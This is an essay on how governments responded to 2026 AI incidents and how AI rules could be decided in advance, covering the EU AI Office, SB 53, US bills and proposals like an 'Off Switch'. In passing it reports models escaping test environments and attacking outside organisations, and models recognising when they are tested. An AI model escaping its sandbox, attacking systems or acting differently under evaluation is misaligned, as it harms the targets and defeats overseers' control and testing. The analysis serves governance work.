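California's definition requires training on "a broad data set". Lawyers could dispute whether that covers a system that learned entirely from its own trial and error, as AlphaZero learned board games. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its results, so that definition would apply to any training method. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists, among other things, a contribution to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people and a model evading its developer's control.

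These laws would probably cover another change as modest as reasoning training, at least if a large company made it. They would be much less likely to cover a cheap system from an unknown group, and people would also have the least warning of such a system.

### What the warnings of 2026 produced

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers within weeks, on 2 August.

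The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced the request in mid-October. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

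It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the EU's main AI law does not apply at the stage when a new kind of system would probably first become dangerous. SB 53 is stronger here because it also requires large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally.

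Liu, who writes about AI in robots, counts a government as having responded when it changes an enforceable duty, starts a formal review or delivers funded help, but not when it makes public statements or holds preliminary consultations. In early December, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission said that it had so far only sent requests for information. By Liu's test, the EU had probably not yet responded, although it was close to doing so.

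Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills written by members of the US Congress as of 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

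None of the bills is law, and any that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January will have to start again. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after it became law. If the new Congress introduced the bill in January 2027 and passed it as quickly as California passed SB 53, which took 265 days, those measures would begin in March 2029. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers before then.

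President Trump's statements changed over the same months, though not steadily in one direction. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks matter because bills usually become law with his signature, but they create no new duties for companies.

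Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people shrugged off earlier warning signs and may respond to a larger shock weakly or in the wrong way. After COVID, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause of the pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so.

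They expect AI disasters to be especially easy to misread. A superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

The events of 2026 fit the first half of their claim better than the second. Governments have not yet imposed any new duty because of the summer's incidents, but the EU asked the right questions about security and outside evaluation. The incidents also did limited damage, so a mild reaction to them is weak evidence about how governments would react to thousands of deaths. Governments can move very fast after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the 2001 attacks, and regulators authorised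 the first COVID vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. In both cases much of the work had already been done, through earlier Justice Department proposals and decades of vaccine research. A disaster gives governments a reason to act quickly, but they will tend to use whatever plans are ready, as Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude.

### Deciding more in advance

Standing powers save the most time because officials can act on a warning without waiting for a new law. The AI Office could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in October only because legislators had agreed on its powers almost three years earlier. Such powers require a permanent staff of specialists, whom AI companies would pay far more and who may have little to do in quiet years. The main objection is that officials may misuse broad powers by blocking harmless products or favouring large companies that can afford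 lawyers, and that courts can correct such decisions only slowly.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a much stronger version, which they call an "Off Switch". Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and decide later whether to use them. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who don't should want the option. They admit the plan would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. It also relies heavily on monitoring specialised chips, so it would work badly against a method that needed only a few. backslashN worries that existing methods pose the same problem, now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute they can need.

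Rules triggered by measured capabilities would be more robust than compute thresholds. A legislature could decide today that any system able to complete a certain kind of cyberattack unaided must meet specific security requirements, whatever method its developers used. The rule would apply as soon as a system passed the test. Developers would have to spend time and money on testing, probably again with every important update, and somebody would have to keep the tests current.

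The main objection to such triggers is poor measurement. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a developer could avoid testing for an ability it didn't want to find. Some measures would also stop working if the paradigm changed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. It would also be of little use for a system that doesn't learn by predicting text.

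Outsiders also need to see the results. METR was allowed to state whether its conclusions about Anthropic depended on evidence the company had removed, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could hardly impose an expensive duty based on evidence it was not allowed to describe. It would need a legal right to the data and a way to show the data to a judge confidentially.

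Incident reporting is the least burdensome of these measures. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. The burden is mostly staff time and the risk that a report will be used in a lawsuit. The main objection is that a report comes after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems, though outside evaluators would reduce that effect. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and that these evaluators will report incidents. It also proposes to publish how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides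 its computing power. These figures could reveal a new method before its release, but only at a company that chose to publish them.

Emergency plans would settle who decides what in the first days after a serious warning. Barnett and Scher list how to design such plans, for AI companies as well as governments, as an open research question. They want the plans to cover limiting the immediate harm and learning the right lessons. A plan might name the official who can order a model's servers shut down, and list experts with security clearance who can examine the model the same day. Writing and rehearsing a plan would cost little compared with a regulator. But planners might prepare for the wrong emergency, as the drafters of the AI Act did when they listed techniques and overlooked general-purpose models. Governments may also keep emergency powers long after they need them. An automatic expiry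 date would limit that danger, though it could force a parliament to debate the powers again during a crisis.
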